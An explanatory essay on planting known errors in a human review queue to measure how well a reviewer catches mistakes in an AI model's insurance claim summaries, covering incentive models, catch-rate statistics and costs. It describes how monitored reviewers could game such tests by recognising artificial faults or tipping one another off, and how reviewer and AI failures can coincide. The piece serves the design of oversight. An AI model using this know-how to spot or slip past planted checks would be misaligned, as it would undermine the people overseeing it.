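Paying $20 for every correct report isn't enough, because Bob can say "no mismatch" without counting and be right nine times in ten. Ann could test him on more than a quarter of nights, or pay much more for a correct "mismatch", as in the last row. If she tests him on one night in 100, that payment would have to exceed $500.

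Rahman's formal model has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. If Friday always worked, Robinson would have nothing to find and stop looking, and then Friday would stop working. The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to shirk now and then, and pays Robinson only when his report matches what Friday was told to do. Rahman acknowledges that real employers may be unable to afford the payments his model needs, but suggests that future earnings can replace them. For Marsh, the prospect of keeping her job might serve the same purpose as Bob's $60.

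The insurer shouldn't copy Ann's rule exactly, because it works only if nobody else takes money. If Bob reported a waiter's theft on a night when Ann took nothing, he would lose his pay. Marsh's queue is full of real errors, so the insurer should score her only on summaries whose correct answer it already knows, and have someone check her other rejections before judging them.

Some experimental evidence supports paying more for rare finds. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. How often a target appeared still affected detection more than the reward did.

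### Planting errors in a review queue

Rahman lists several organisations that already test people this way. The US Transportation Security Administration has used projected images and smuggled weapons, shops hire people to pose as customers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk has mixed images of known quality into batches that paid workers check. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a one-off test of the same kind.

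To test Marsh, the insurer would first collect real mistakes its model has made, such as a wrong cause of damage, a wrong amount or an omitted exclusion. It would then put each kind of mistake into a correct summary of another claim. Invented errors are easier to produce, but they may be far easier for both people and detectors to notice.

The altered summary then joins the queue at a random time, with the usual layout and a plausible reason for the flag. Marsh should know that some summaries are tests, but not which ones. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted tumours because hospitals could not deceive professional radiologists about such a scheme. The system keeps the correct summary in a separate store, and the release software blocks the altered one whatever Marsh decides. After she answers, the system shows her the error and logs the result as a test, so nobody later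 mistakes it for a real review.

The insurer could also insert the fault earlier, before the software that flags summaries, to test the detector and the reviewer together, much as a smuggled weapon tests a whole checkpoint. If the fault never reached Marsh, the miss would count against the detector, not her.

Suppose the insurer plants one error each working day and Marsh catches 14 of 20 in a month. Her catch rate is 70 percent, but with so few tests the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent. Results for each type of error are even less certain.

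| Planted error | Caught | Catch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65 to 100% |
| Omitted exclusion | 4 of 7 | 57% | 25 to 84% |
| Wrong cause of damage | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19 to 81% |
| All | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48 to 85% |

The table gives the insurer a reason to look into causes and exclusions, but it doesn't prove that Marsh is worse at them. The insurer would need about 80 tests, or four months, to estimate her overall rate within ten percentage points, and more than 300 tests to estimate it within five. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data to get a large enough sample and using a large, representative library of threats. If ten reviewers each had 20 tests, the insurer could estimate the team's rate within about six points after one month.

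Monthly standards for individual reviewers are therefore risky. If the insurer retrained anyone who caught fewer than 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, a reviewer whose true catch rate was 70 percent would fall short about one month in nine. She would have roughly a three in four chance of being sent for retraining at least once in a year.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, published in July 2026, proposes a similar scheme for people who review AI-written software. Their employer would plant faults, track each reviewer's catch rate over time, and compare how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong. To measure whether a reviewer tends to miss the faults the AI makes, the paper proposes dividing her miss rate on the AI's own faults by her miss rate on faults planted independently of it. A ratio of 1 means her failures are independent of the AI's, and a higher ratio means the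 two tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose Marsh misses 30 percent of such planted errors, but a careful re-check of past files shows that she missed 60 percent of the model's own. The ratio is 2, and her 70 percent catch rate on planted errors greatly overstates how well she protects the insurer.

The proposal is conceptual. It includes no experiment and no example of a software company that already tracks its reviewers this way. Its author also predicts that when volumes are high, auditing a sample of the AI's reversible actions will catch more faults than having people approve every one. Planted errors would be a good way to test that prediction.

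### Passing the test without doing the review

Once Marsh's job depends on her catch rate, she has a reason to raise it, and the easiest way is to learn what the tests look like. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) points out that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine TIP, and reports a study of the problem with security officers and images from an international airport. An altered summary might similarly be recognizable by an old date or a phrase that the current model never uses, and Marsh could look for those instead of reading the files.

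New faults help to reveal whether a reviewer has learned to recognise the old ones. If she catches 19 of 20 faults that have been in use for months but only 10 of 20 new ones, she probably has. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping the test set secret and changing it regularly. Immediate feedback makes secrecy harder because it shows reviewers which items were tests. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, though planted targets improved detection in their experiment even without it. The insurer could give feedback immediately on training items and later on scored items.

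Reviewers can also warn one another. Rahman concedes that his scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. Marsh and her colleagues could warn one another in a group chat if they all received the same planted claim, so each should get a different one. A manager whose bonus depends on the team's score also has a reason to tip them off. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that, in theory, no one effectively checks the monitors if they are self-interested and watch one another in a chain, neighbours can strike corrupt deals, and rewards and punishments are limited. Real employees usually have some professional pride, which the model excludes, but it is still sensible for someone outside the review team to choose the faults and keep the list.

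A reviewer who rejects every summary catches every planted error, so the insurer should also include summaries that it has carefully checked and found correct, and count how many of them the reviewer rejects. If Marsh catches 14 of 20 bad summaries and rejects 5 of 100 good ones, she is clearly telling them apart, while a colleague who rejects all 120 is not. The good summaries need to be as difficult as the real ones, or a reviewer could reject anything complicated without wrongly rejecting any of them.

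### What the tests cost

Measuring a catch rate takes little of Marsh's time, since one planted summary a day adds about ten minutes. Planting enough errors to keep her alert could take much more. Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every five real ones in their first experiment. At that rate, a queue of 80 flagged summaries would need 16 planted ones, which would add two hours and 40 minutes of work. In that time, the insurer could have more than a dozen real summaries read a second time, which might catch more errors.

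The tests may also damage trust, particularly if reviewers first hear of them when a manager confronts them with a miss. Airport screeners reportedly liked TIP, but they know about it and expect it. Reviewers are more likely to accept the tests if the employer announces them, lets people dispute a result, and responds to a low score by looking at workload and training first. Some planted errors will turn out to be ambiguous, and a reviewer who can show that she was right to approve one should not have it counted as a miss.

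The worst outcome is that a planted error takes effect. A gun image projected onto a screener's monitor stays there, but Marsh could copy an altered summary into an email to the claims staff, and a nightly backup could put it in the archive from which the insurer trains its next model. Someone should confirm at the end of each day that every planted summary is accounted for and that the correct version went out. In software, a planted security flaw should stay in a copy of the code that nobody can release. If an employer cannot reliably stop a planted error from taking effect, as with a live medical record that other staff may act on within minutes, closed cases are safer, though reviewers may then guess that they are being tested.
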